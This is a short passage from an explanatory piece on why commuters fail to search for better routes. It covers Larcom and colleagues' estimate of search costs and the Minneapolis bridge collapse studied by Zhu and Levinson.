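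Searching takes effort, so giving up early can be reasonable. But Larcom and colleagues calculate that a commuter would be justified in not trying one new route for a day only if the trial cost more than £380, which they find implausible. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2017, they conclude more cautiously that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

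Incomplete search may have contributed in Minneapolis too, if the collapse forced some drivers to discover a better route. To distinguish this from indifference and changed demand, researchers would need to know where the same people drove before the collapse and after the reopening. Zhu and Levinson tracked drivers by GPS around the reopening, but traffic counts from before the collapse don't identify individual drivers or their destinations.
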